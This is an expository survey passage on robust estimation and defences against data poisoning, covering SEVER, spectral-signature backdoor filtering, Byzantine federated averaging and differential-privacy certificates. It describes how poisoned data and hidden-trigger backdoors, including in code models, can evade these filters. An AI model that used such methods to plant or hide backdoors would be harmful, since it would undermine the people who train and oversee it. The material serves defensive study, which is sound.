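Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Novembre and colleagues had plotted these data in 2008 along the two directions of greatest variance, and the plot resembled a map of Europe. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added false points to a version of the data with 20 measurements per person, the map disappeared. Removing distant points did not bring it back, but the filter recovered most of it.

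But the filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues comment that any robust algorithm would naturally treat so few as outliers. The filter treats a small group that differs consistently from the majority like a coordinated attack, because in both cases a few points lie far out in a shared direction. Removing such a group does little harm to an estimate of the average, but it matters to anyone who wants the result to describe that group as well.

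### The gap between possible and efficient

Under strong contamination, the best possible error for Gaussian data is of order ε, while the filter guarantees an error of order ε√ln(1/ε). A simple attack shows where the extra factor comes from. The adversary picks a direction and replaces the lowest 1 per cent of the points along it with their mirror images on the other side of the mean. This leaves the squared deviations from the original mean unchanged, so the variance does not rise and the filter stops immediately. But the mean moves by 0.053 standard deviations, about twice the unavoidable error of 0.025. This ratio grows slowly as ε shrinks, reaching about four when ε is one in a million.

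Anyone who knew the direction could take the median along it and get the error back down to 0.025, but there are far too many directions to try. Checking the data's skewness would expose this attack, because the mirrored points make one tail heavier than the other. But an attacker who accepts a slightly smaller shift can also match the skewness and several higher moments (averages of higher powers). With d measurements per point, there are roughly dᵏ moments of order k, so 10,000 measurements give about 10¹⁶ moments of order four, counting every ordering separately.

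In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used this difficulty to prove a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the result as evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the filter's error by more than a constant factor. It is not a proof, because an algorithm might use the data in some other way, although Blanc and colleagues knew of no provably robust algorithm that needs to do so.

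This conflicts with the April 2026 lecture notes of Hopkins and colleagues. They state that an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order ε for normal distributions under strong contamination, even when the covariance is unknown, as long as the variance is at most 1 in every direction. However, they give no algorithm for this rate, and the filter they describe achieves √ε. The corresponding theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues has an extra factor of √ln(1/ε) and assumes a known covariance. The estimator in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* reaches order ε but takes exponential time. The notes are therefore right that an error of order ε is possible, but they probably omit a logarithmic factor from the rate for efficient algorithms. This makes little practical difference, since √ln(1/ε) is only 2.1 at ε = 1%.

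The extra factor can be avoided in Huber's model, where the attacker can only add points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas et al., 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for that model with an error of order ε. The mirror attack fails there because it depends on deleting clean points to make room for the false ones.

The gap is wider for clean data with thin tails but an unknown covariance. A filter that checks only variances cannot guarantee an error better than √ε for such data, although much smaller errors are possible in principle. To do better, an algorithm must verify that fourth or higher powers of the deviations are also small in every direction, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for arbitrary data. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and Its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) proved that a fast check exists whenever the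 tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. Efficient algorithms can therefore come close to the best possible error for all such data, though the time and the number of examples they need rise steeply with the power they check.

In *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025), Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues consider a weaker attacker. Each false point comes from the same bell curve as the clean data, but with a centre the attacker chooses, like the scattered false points in the earlier example. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and, given enough data, finds the true mean to any desired accuracy, even when a fixed share of the points are false. This is possible because the attacker can choose each false point's centre but cannot remove the random noise around it.

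## From estimating a mean to training a model

Developers usually train a model by gradient descent. At each step they compute the gradient of every training example's loss with respect to the parameters, average these gradients, and move the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Corrupted examples can affect training only through these averages. Developers can therefore train a model on contaminated data by replacing the average with a method that estimates a mean accurately from contaminated data. The data points are then the examples' gradients, and the dimension d is the number of parameters.

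### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, start from the fact that the gradient of the risk is itself a mean:

∇R(θ) = the average of ∇ℓ(θ, z) over the clean distribution.

Ordinary gradient descent estimates the gradient of the expected loss by averaging over the training data. Prasad and colleagues instead use a robust estimate, which they compute with the halving algorithm of Lai and colleagues.

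In the earlier regression, the true slope is 2 and 1 per cent of the points are false, at x = 10, y = 0. An example's gradient is −x(y − xθ), where θ is the fitted slope. Suppose the noise in the clean y values has a standard deviation of 1. When θ reaches 1, the clean gradients average −1, which pushes θ higher, but every false point has a gradient of 100. Because the false points make up 1 per cent of the data, they almost exactly cancel the clean gradients, and ordinary training stops at θ = 0.995. The clean gradients have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 at that point, so the false ones lie nearly 60 standard deviations from the clean average. A trimmed mean discards them, and θ rises to within a few hundredths of 2.

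A robust estimate still has some error, and training repeats that error at every step. Prasad and colleagues show that the errors do not build up if the risk is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive minimum in every direction. Suppose each step leaves the parameters at most κ times as far from the best ones as before, plus at most b for the error in the gradient. After t steps, starting from a distance D, they are at most

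κᵗD + b/(1 − κ)

away, because the errors add up to no more than b(1 + κ + κ² + …). With κ = 0.5, b = 0.01 and D = 10, the starting distance contributes only 0.00001 after 20 steps, and the total error settles at 0.02 or less.

Part of the gradient error grows with distance from the best parameters, because prediction errors are larger farther away and the clean gradients are more spread out. This part raises κ. If contamination is too high relative to the curvature of the risk, κ reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations with heavy contamination, the algorithm never left its starting point.

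For linear regression on a large sample, the final error is of order √(ε ln d) times the standard deviation of the noise. The proof requires bounds on the higher moments of the features and the noise. It also uses a fresh batch of data at every step, which Prasad and colleagues regard as a convenience for the proof.

One could also robustly estimate the average products of features with outputs and of features with one another, once each, and compute the regression parameters from these two averages. But the products of features with outputs vary more when the true parameters are large, so this method's error grows with the size of those parameters. By contrast, the gradients near the best parameters vary only because of the noise.

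Prasad and colleagues simulated regressions with 10 per cent contamination in both features and outputs. As the number of features grew, their method's error stayed close to 0.1, while the errors of least squares, Huber's loss and three other methods increased. In a classification test, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean label wrong. They also reconstructed photographs of faces after covering up to 28 per cent of the pixels with random blocks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their method's typical error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best reconstruction possible with their set of basic face patterns.

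### SEVER: train, filter, retrain

A round of filtering costs more than a step of gradient descent, so robust estimates at every step are expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed an algorithm, SEVER, that filters only after training:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters.
3. Run one round of the filter, with these gradients as the data points.
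4. If the filter removes nothing, return the model. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the remaining examples.

When training ends, the average gradient over all the training data is about zero. If the model is not optimal for the clean examples, their gradients average to some non-zero vector g, and the false examples must cancel it. At ε = 1%, clean examples outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so the false gradients must on average be 99 times as long as g and point the other way. In the regression above, g is −1.005 and each false point has a gradient of 99.5. Gradients that long add to the variance, so if the filter stops because no direction has a variance above V, then

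‖g‖ ≤ √(εV / (1 − ε)),

which is the same bound as for the error of a filtered mean.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns parameters at which the gradient of the clean risk has length of order σ√ε, plus any error the learner makes on clean data. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The theorem covers strong contamination but requires the clean gradients to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every parameter setting the learner may choose. The dataset must also be large enough for the average clean gradient to be close to its true value at all of these settings.

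If the risk is strongly convex, a small gradient implies that the parameters are close to the best ones. With a gradient of length 0.3 and a curvature of at least 1 in every direction, the parameters are at most 0.3 from the best ones, and the risk is at most 0.045 above its minimum. If the curvature can be as low as 0.01, these bounds rise to 30 and 4.5. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee only that the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, or about 0.3 at ε = 1%. For least squares with d features, they guarantee a parameter error of order √ε, but the proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With 500 features and ε = 1%, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ examples, whereas their simulations with 500 features used 5,000.

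### What a small gradient is worth for a neural network

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so only the bound on the gradient remains. A near-zero gradient means that no small change to the parameters would improve the clean risk much. The clean risk may still be high, because a non-convex loss can have many stationary points, some much worse than others. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker could try to steer training toward a bad one.

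Training on clean data has no better guarantee in general. Developers rely on their experience that training usually finds good stationary points, but most of that experience comes from training without an attacker.

A network with a backdoor can also meet SEVER's guarantee, because the backdoor hardly affects the clean risk or its gradient. And if a large network fits all its training data almost perfectly, every example has a gradient close to zero, including the poisoned ones, so the gradients give the filter very little information for separating poisoned examples from clean ones.

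### SEVER on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER only on linear models. One dataset came from drug discovery and had 4,084 entries with 410 features each. They added false points that pulled the model towards predicting zero for everything. When the false points amounted to 10 per cent of the clean data, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 for training on the uncorrupted data. SEVER's excess error over training on the uncorrupted data was about a third smaller than that of the best alternative. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence once contamination was high enough, because they mainly discarded good data and so increased the share of false points.

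The second task was to recognise spam among Enron emails, using about 5,000 features per email. Diakonikolas and colleagues used an attack method from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). The classifier's error was 3 per cent on uncorrupted data. When 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, the worst attack raised the error to 7.3 per cent with SEVER and to between 13.4 and 20.5 per cent with the alternatives.

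With 3 per cent of poison, SEVER's worst error was 13.5 per cent. The error was at most 7 per cent in 42 of the 48 attacks, but much higher in the other six. In those six, the classifier initially labelled some of the poisoned emails as the attacker wanted, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. They became detectable only after the filter had removed other poisoned emails and the classifier had changed. The original experiments stopped after two rounds of filtering. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4 per cent in all six cases, although the attacks were not re-optimised against three rounds.

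The program also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It removes a fixed share of examples in each round, based on the true ε, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. A developer would have to guess ε and the number of rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that clean gradients often vary greatly in a few directions and little in the rest. The theorem's σ then has to be large enough for those few directions, which weakens the guarantee in all the others.

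### Cleaning the data before training

A common defence against poisoning is data sanitisation, which removes examples that look unusual and trains on the rest. Trying it against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore derived an approximate upper bound on the damage from any attack that adds points. Write r for the number of poisoned examples per clean one, so that r = ε/(1 − ε). The argument has four steps:

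1. The model's average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training examples. This is an assumption, which is reasonable for large datasets and suitably regularised models.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples that survive the cleaning can only increase the total.
3. The defender's model minimises this total, so any other model θ has at least as high a total on the same data. This assumes that the cleaning removes no clean examples that matter.
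4. For a fixed θ, the attacker can do most damage by placing all the poison at the permitted point where the loss of θ is highest.

For every θ, the loss on new data is therefore at most about

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + r · (highest loss of θ on any example that the cleaning permits).

The best bound comes from the θ that makes this sum smallest. This bound is low if some model does well on the clean data and at least tolerably on everything that gets through the cleaning. Step 3 requires that training finds the minimum, so the bound does not extend to neural networks.

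Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the true centre of each class. The defence removed examples too far from their class's centre, either in total distance or along the line between the two centres. They tested linear classifiers on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4 per cent, and their upper bounds on the error were 7 and 10 per cent. But on IMDB film reviews, 3 poisoned reviews for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent.

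The reviews are easier to attack because the classifier uses 89,527 words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. These words give an attacker many ways to alter a review without moving it suspiciously far from the centre of its class. The digit images have only 784 pixels, and their two classes are well separated.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, this made little difference on the image tasks. With 30, an attack raised the error from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. The poison had moved the estimated centres, so the defence accepted points it would otherwise have rejected. As Loh described, recognising outliers already requires a fairly robust estimate.

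The bound is more useful for choosing a defence than for guaranteeing that a finished model is safe. Computing it requires clean data, and a developer with a clean version of the training set would not need the defence. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest testing a defence on similar known datasets.

Koh and colleagues then attacked five types of sanitisation at once. The defences removed examples that were far from their class's centre, far from it along the line between the centres, far from their nearest neighbours, poorly fitted by a first model, or outside the main directions of variation in the data. Earlier attacks had failed against these defences. With 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the new attacks raised the error on the Enron emails from 3 to 24 per cent and on the IMDB reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. The attackers knew the clean training data, the defence and the test set,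 which real attackers may not.

Looking for unusual examples works best when the errors are independent, as typing errors are. An attacker can coordinate the poison so that each poisoned example looks normal. Koh and colleagues found that poisoned examples need not have a high loss under the final model either, so discarding the examples that fit worst does not solve the problem.

They also found that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to attack, even though a larger penalty λ limits how far any example can move the model. A flexible model can often fit a few poisoned examples without changing its predictions elsewhere, but a heavily penalised one cannot fit both the poisoned and the clean data, so the poisoned examples keep worsening its fit to the clean ones. The earlier limit of 2ε/λ on the damage still holds for the models it covers, but the actual damage can rise with λ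 while staying below that limit.

### Filtering on a network's internal features

All these attacks aimed to raise the average error, which backdoors leave almost unchanged. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for backdoors in the values that a network computes internally from each input, known as its features or representation. Their procedure runs as follows:

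1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the features of every training image with that label, taken from one of the network's last layers.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most, and score each image by its squared deviation from the class average along it.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores from each class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

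Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to photographs of aeroplanes and labels them as birds. Apart from the pixel, nothing in these photographs suggests a bird, so the network can fit the labels only by giving the pixel a lot of weight. The network's features then shift in the same direction for every poisoned image. In the raw images, one pixel is negligible compared with the natural variation among photographs, and Tran and colleagues' method did not work when they applied it to those images directly.

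Let ε be the contamination fraction within one class, σ² the most that the features of either group vary in any direction, and D the distance between the average features of the clean and the poisoned images. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance, as in the filter for means. Tran and colleagues prove that if

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then cutting at a suitable distance along the top direction removes all but a fraction ε of the poisoned images and loses less than a fraction ε of the clean ones. The gap has to be about 8σ if 10 per cent of the class is poison, 11σ for 5 per cent, and 24σ for 1 per cent. The less poison there is, the more it has to stand out.

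They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes of 5,000. Adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, about 0.5 or 1 per cent of the whole training set, was usually enough to create a backdoor. The table gives some of the results with 250 poisoned images. "Success rate" is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

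| Attacker's class | Success rate before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success rate after retraining | Rate for a network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter tended to miss more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker, which fits the explanation that it detects the weight the network gives to the trigger. Even the 57 poisoned images that the filter missed in the first case were too few to reinstall the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92 and 93 per cent, although the method removes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned images from every class. With 250 suspected images, it removes 3,750 in total, about 7 per cent of the training set, and nearly all of these are clean.

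To test whether natural variation within a class could hide the poison, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets. Their method still removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. They also tried robust optimisation methods similar to those in SEVER and in the work of Prasad and colleagues. These did not reliably find the poison, probably because a network with a backdoor fits the poisoned images well, so their gradients are small even though their features are unusual.

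Tran and colleagues observed that an undetectable attack would have to prevent the spectral signature from arising. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that largely prevented it. The poisoned images had features that hardly differed from those of clean images in the same class. The test favoured the defence by revealing which class contained the poison. In each case, 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and the defence flagged 135 images. It caught almost half of the poisoned images in one case, but in most cases it caught none. Flagging 135 images at random would catch about 17 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must usually have been closer than average to the centre of their class along the direction the defence examined.

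Filtering on features therefore depends on a condition that the attacker can influence. In mean estimation, a false point must lie far from the other data to do much harm, which makes it detectable. A poisoned image, however, can help create a backdoor in the network without having unusual features. Some researchers even argue that, without extra assumptions, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

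Later work applied spectral signatures to models that read and write computer code. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), earlier researchers had detected simple triggers in simple code models at high rates, but it was unclear whether the method would protect against stealthier triggers. Researchers had also begun to examine several directions of high variance instead of only the first. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (October 2025) studies how best to configure the method. Every attack in that paper had a 100 per cent success rate, even with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and the paper describes an effective defence as urgently needed. Seven years after their introduction, spectral signatures were still a starting point for new defences, but the problem of detecting backdoors in code models remained unsolved.

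### Robust averaging among many machines

In federated learning, many users or machines train a model together without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant returns a gradient computed from its own data, and the server averages the gradients. As with any mean, one participant can move this average anywhere by sending a large enough gradient. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. The usual defence is to replace the average with a robust estimate, such as the geometric median.

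Some researchers considered false gradients an unrealistic threat when the machines belong to trusted organisations, but a trustworthy machine may still hold false data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, false data can do as much harm as false gradients.

In this setting, every user n has a personal model θₙ, and the server maintains a shared model ρ. Training minimises the users' losses plus a penalty, such as λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², that keeps each personal model close to the shared one. The theorem states that, for any target model, a malicious user can bring ρ to the target by sending a convergent sequence of false gradients if and only if the user can bring ρ arbitrarily close to the target by supplying false data and otherwise following the rules. The losses must be convex,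 and any user who supplies enough honest data must end up with the personal model that those data imply, whatever the other users do. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient a user sends depends only on the gap between the shared model and the user's personal model. For any gradient that a malicious user might settle on, some personal model would therefore produce it, at least approximately. Enough data can make the user's machine learn any personal model, so a suitable dataset has the same effect as the false gradient.

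The theorem lets a malicious user supply any amount of data, so its bound depends on the share of users who are malicious, not the share of examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if at least half of the users are malicious. If F of N users are malicious and F is less than N/2, the shared model's worst-case distance from the average of the honest users' preferred models is at least F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

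For example, suppose that 90 users report 0, 10 report 1, and 10 of these users are malicious. If the malicious users are the ones who report 1, the honest users all agree on 0, and a robust algorithm has to return 0. But the malicious users may be among those who report 0. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11, and the algorithm is wrong by that amount. If ε is the malicious share of users, F/(N − F) equals ε/(1 − ε), the same expression as in Huber's model and under malicious noise. Disagreement among honest users limits stability here, as the spread of clean data does for a mean.

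Robust averaging can still prevent a complete takeover. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran an experiment with ten honest users, who each had 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and one malicious user who wanted the shared model to mislabel every digit. The malicious user succeeded under the squared penalty but failed under the plain distance λ‖ρ − θₙ‖. The squared penalty makes the shared model the mean of the personal models, while the plain distance makes it their geometric median, which limits each user's pull on it to λ. When the attack used only false data, the malicious user needed 2,000 examples, about 3 per cent of the total. But the geometric median's error can still grow with the number of parameters.

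Robust averaging also gives less weight to honest users with unusual views. In content moderation, for instance, people disagree about which words are abusive, and Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that ignoring outliers may amount to ignoring minorities.

The equivalence does not hold for deep networks in general. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so a user's data do not determine a single set of parameters. The theorem does essentially apply if the users train only the last layer and keep the others fixed, as developers often do when they adapt an existing network to a new task. To carry out such an attack with data alone, the malicious user must also be able to produce inputs with the internal features the attack requires.

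## Algorithmic stability and differential privacy compared

Filters detect unusual examples and robust averages limit their influence, so both work poorly against poison that resembles clean data. An alternative is to limit the effect of every example, suspicious or not. Learning theorists developed one version of this idea, uniform stability, to explain why models do well on new data. Computer scientists developed another, differential privacy, to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. Both also limit the damage an attacker can do by poisoning.

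### Uniform stability

A learner A has uniform stability β if, for every dataset S, every S′ that differs from S in one example, and every possible example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β.

This version replaces an example where Bousquet and Elisseeff's removes one. A learner that satisfies theirs with β satisfies this one with 2β.

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to bound the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. Suppose that S′ is S with the example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one. The model A(S′) is trained without zᵢ, so its loss on zᵢ is, on average, its loss on new data. The loss of A(S) on zᵢ is a training loss, and uniform stability keeps the two losses within β of each other. Averaged over samples, the expected loss on new data therefore exceeds the training loss by at most β. They also proved a bound that holds for nearly every sample, but it is useful only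 if β shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The same definition limits the effect of contamination. Replacing k examples is equivalent to making k single replacements in sequence. The definition covers every dataset, including the partly poisoned ones in between, so each replacement changes any loss by at most β, and all k together change it by at most kβ. If β = c/n for some constant c, contaminating a fraction ε of the data changes any loss by at most cε. This bound holds for each input separately, including the loan applicant's own application and any input that contains a trigger.

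Uniform stability is useless for a deterministic learner if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Such a loss can change only by 0 or 1, so a bound β below 1 would mean that replacing one training example never changes any prediction. Since one can turn any dataset into any other by replacing examples one at a time, the learner would have to ignore its data. Uniform stability is therefore useful only for learners that output a score or make random choices.

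Weaker kinds of algorithmic stability offer little protection against an attacker. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which the prediction on a random test input is likely to stay the same when a fresh random example replaces a given training example. An attacker can replace many examples and choose which ones after seeing the test input. Hanneke and colleagues call a prediction's ability to survive such an attack "prediction stability".

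### The bound for strongly convex objectives

Uniform stability is easy to prove for a learner that minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², if the loss is convex and its gradients have length at most L. The objective is then λ-strongly convex, so its gradients at two points a distance D apart differ by at least λD. Let θ be the parameters learned from S, and θ′ those learned after an attacker replaces a fraction ε of S.

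1. The gradient of the old objective is zero at θ, because θ minimises it.
2. The new objective differs only in the εn replaced examples. Each replacement changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so the new objective's gradient at θ has length at most 2Lε.
3. The new objective's gradient is zero at θ′. By strong convexity, λ‖θ − θ′‖ is therefore at most 2Lε.

So

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ 2Lε/λ,

which has the same form as the earlier bound for kernel methods. The loss on any example changes by at most L times this distance. Setting ε = 1/n gives uniform stability with β = 2L²/(λn).

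For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the gradient of the loss has length at most L = 1. With λ = 0.1, an attacker who controls a fraction ε = 1% of the data can move the trained parameters by at most 0.2. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient λθ balances an average loss gradient of length at most L, so the trained parameters have length at most L/λ = 10. Every model the learner could return therefore lies in a ball of diameter 20, and the attacker can move the model by at most 1% of that diameter.

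Theorists often let λ shrink like 1/√n, which balances stability against the error that the penalty introduces. With L = 1, the bound then behaves in opposite ways for a single example and for a fixed fraction:

| Examples, n | λ | Largest move, one example replaced | Largest move, 1% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 20 |

Theorists who study the gap between training and test error need only the bounds in the column for one example, which improve as the dataset grows. The bounds in the last column, for an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, get worse as the dataset grows, as the bound for kernel methods did. A proof that a learner generalises well may therefore give no information about its resistance to contamination.

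The bound also fails if gradients are unbounded. For the mean height, λ is 1, but the gradient grows with a point's distance from the mean, which is why the entry of 10,000 cm shifted the mean so much. If the clerk's software accepts only heights between 150 and 190 cm, L is 40, and the bound for one false entry in 100 is 0.8 cm, although the mean can actually shift by at most 0.4 cm.

A neural network's loss is usually not strongly convex, and its gradients are usually unbounded. Developers can bound the gradients by clipping them, which means shortening any gradient that exceeds a chosen length. No similarly simple method makes the loss convex, but adding noise during training can partly substitute for strong convexity.

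### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomised algorithm A is differentially private with parameter α if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and every set T of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^α · P[A(S′) ∈ T].

If α (usually called ε in the privacy literature) is small, someone who sees the output can learn very little about any one person's record, because the output would have been almost as likely with a different record in its place.

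For example, a statistician who accepts only heights between 150 and 190 cm can publish a private mean by adding random noise. With 100 people, changing one record moves the mean by at most 0.4 cm. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every 4 cm from zero. Shifting this distribution by 0.4 cm changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^0.1, so α is 0.1. The noise adds a typical error of 4 cm, which is large. With 10,000 people, one record has a hundredth of the effect, so noise of about 0.04 cm gives the same α.

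A developer can make a uniformly stable learner private by adding noise in proportion to how far one example can move the parameters. Conversely, every private learner is uniformly stable on average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one record changes its expected value by at most e^α − 1, or about 0.105 for α = 0.1. But uniform stability covers only the loss the developer has chosen, whereas differential privacy covers the probability of every possible outcome, including outcomes the developer has never thought of, such as a particular wrong answer to a particular trigger.

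The three kinds of stability compare as follows.

| | Records changed | Datasets covered | What changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | One | All | The loss on every possible example |
| Differential privacy | One | All | The probability of every set of outputs |
| Robust estimation | A fraction ε | Typical clean samples | The estimate |

To find out what privacy guarantees when k records change, change them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^α, so k steps multiply it by at most e^(kα). This property is called group privacy. For α = 0.1:

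- **k = 10.** The factor is e, or about 2.7. If a model trained on clean data gives a certain wrong answer with probability 1 per cent, ten poisoned records can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent.
- **k = 1,000.** The factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees practically nothing.

If an outcome has a probability of 1 per cent on clean data, the guarantee no longer limits that probability once 47 records are poisoned. Even for an outcome with a clean probability of one in a million, this happens at 139 records. These thresholds do not depend on the size of the dataset, so at a fixed α, differential privacy protects against a certain number of poisoned records rather than a certain share of the dataset.

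### Privacy as a defence against poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a bound on an attacker's success. They suppose that the attacker knows the training data and the learner but cannot see the random noise. The attacker assigns each model a cost C of zero or more, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. Let J(S) be the average cost when the learner trains on S. If the attacker changes at most k records, then

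J(S′) ≥ e^(−kα) · J(S).

The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that plots the probability that the quantity exceeds a, for a ≥ 0. By group privacy, changing k records can lower each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kα), so the same limit applies to the area. An attacker who wants to divide the average by τ therefore has to change at least (ln τ)/α records. With α = 0.1, that is 7 records to halve the average and 24 to cut it to a tenth. If the attacker instead wants to raise a loss, changing k records can multiply its average by at most e^(kα).

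Many practical algorithms satisfy only approximate differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Ma and colleagues show that their bound then no longer rules out an attack that reduces the cost to zero. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a clean cost of half its maximum, the bound rules out such an attack only if it changes at most 85 records.

To measure how much protection remains in practice, Ma and colleagues wrote an attack that adjusts the poisoned records by gradient descent. They tested it on logistic and ridge regression, with noise added to either the training objective or the finished parameters. In one test with 317 artificial points and α = 0.1, the attack tried to make the learner return a particular set of parameters. The attacker's average loss was 3.43 when the attack could change ten points and 1.20 when it could change all of them.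 With all 317 points changed, the theorem allows the loss to fall by a factor of more than 10¹³ from its value on clean data.

Ma and colleagues suggest that their attack may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it does not account for how the learner works. The noise probably contributes too, because it scatters the parameters around the target even when the attacker writes the entire dataset. For the same reason, an honest developer cannot get exactly the right parameters.

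They also tried the attack on real data. In records of 310 orthopaedic patients, they targeted ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae and brought their average loss, measured against the false label "normal", below that of a coin toss. In data on 1,598 red wines, with α = 1, the goal was to have one of the worst wines rated as excellent, and changing 100 records moved the prediction much closer to that rating. In both cases the attacker could change far too many records for the theorem to offer protection. On the artificial data, with the number of changed records held at 100, the attack also became more effective as α rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

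### Certificates from private training

Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns averages, but differential privacy can also provide a certificate for a single prediction, which is a proof that the prediction will stay the same if up to a given number of training examples change. The developer trains many models on the same data with independent noise and takes a majority vote over their predictions. Suppose there are two labels and each model predicts the winning one with probability 0.9. After k training examples change, each model predicts the other label with probability at most 0.1 × e^(kα). For α = 0.1, this bound stays below one half up to k = 16, so altering 16 or fewer examples cannot change the outcome of the vote.

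The developer does not need clean data to compute this number. Differential privacy is symmetric in the two datasets, so if the developer's data contain up to 16 poisoned records, the vote is the same as it would have been with clean data. But the certificate applies only to the vote, and strictly to the vote of infinitely many models. A single model trained the same way gives the other label 10 per cent of the time even without an attack.

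Larger certificates require many more models. If every model agrees, 29 models are enough to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the winning label has a probability of at least 0.9. A probability of 0.999 gives a certificate of 62 records, but establishing that probability takes about 3,000 models. With α = 1, the same 3,000 models give a certificate of only six records.

For neural networks, the standard private method is DP-SGD, a noisy form of gradient descent. At every step it includes each example with a small probability γ, clips the gradients of the included examples, and adds normally distributed noise. Clipping enforces the limit L, and the noise hides each example's remaining influence.

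Group privacy is a crude way to analyse this method, because it treats k changes as k separate worst cases. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses all the changed examples together. If γ is 0.00256, for example, about 77 per cent of the steps use none of 100 changed examples. The paper works out how distinguishable a single step is for each combination of added and removed examples, then combines the steps numerically. On the standard small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, this certified more than an earlier type of analysis did. The paper also found that a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues had ignored how the changed examples' combined effect on a step grows with their number, so it compared its results with a corrected version too.

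The 2026 paper also certifies predictions against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack. The developer also adds noise to the test image, which counts as one more private step in the analysis. In one MNIST experiment, the certificate covers changes to the test image of up to 0.2 in Euclidean distance. This is small compared with a typical trigger. Turning nine black pixels white, for example, is a change of 3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

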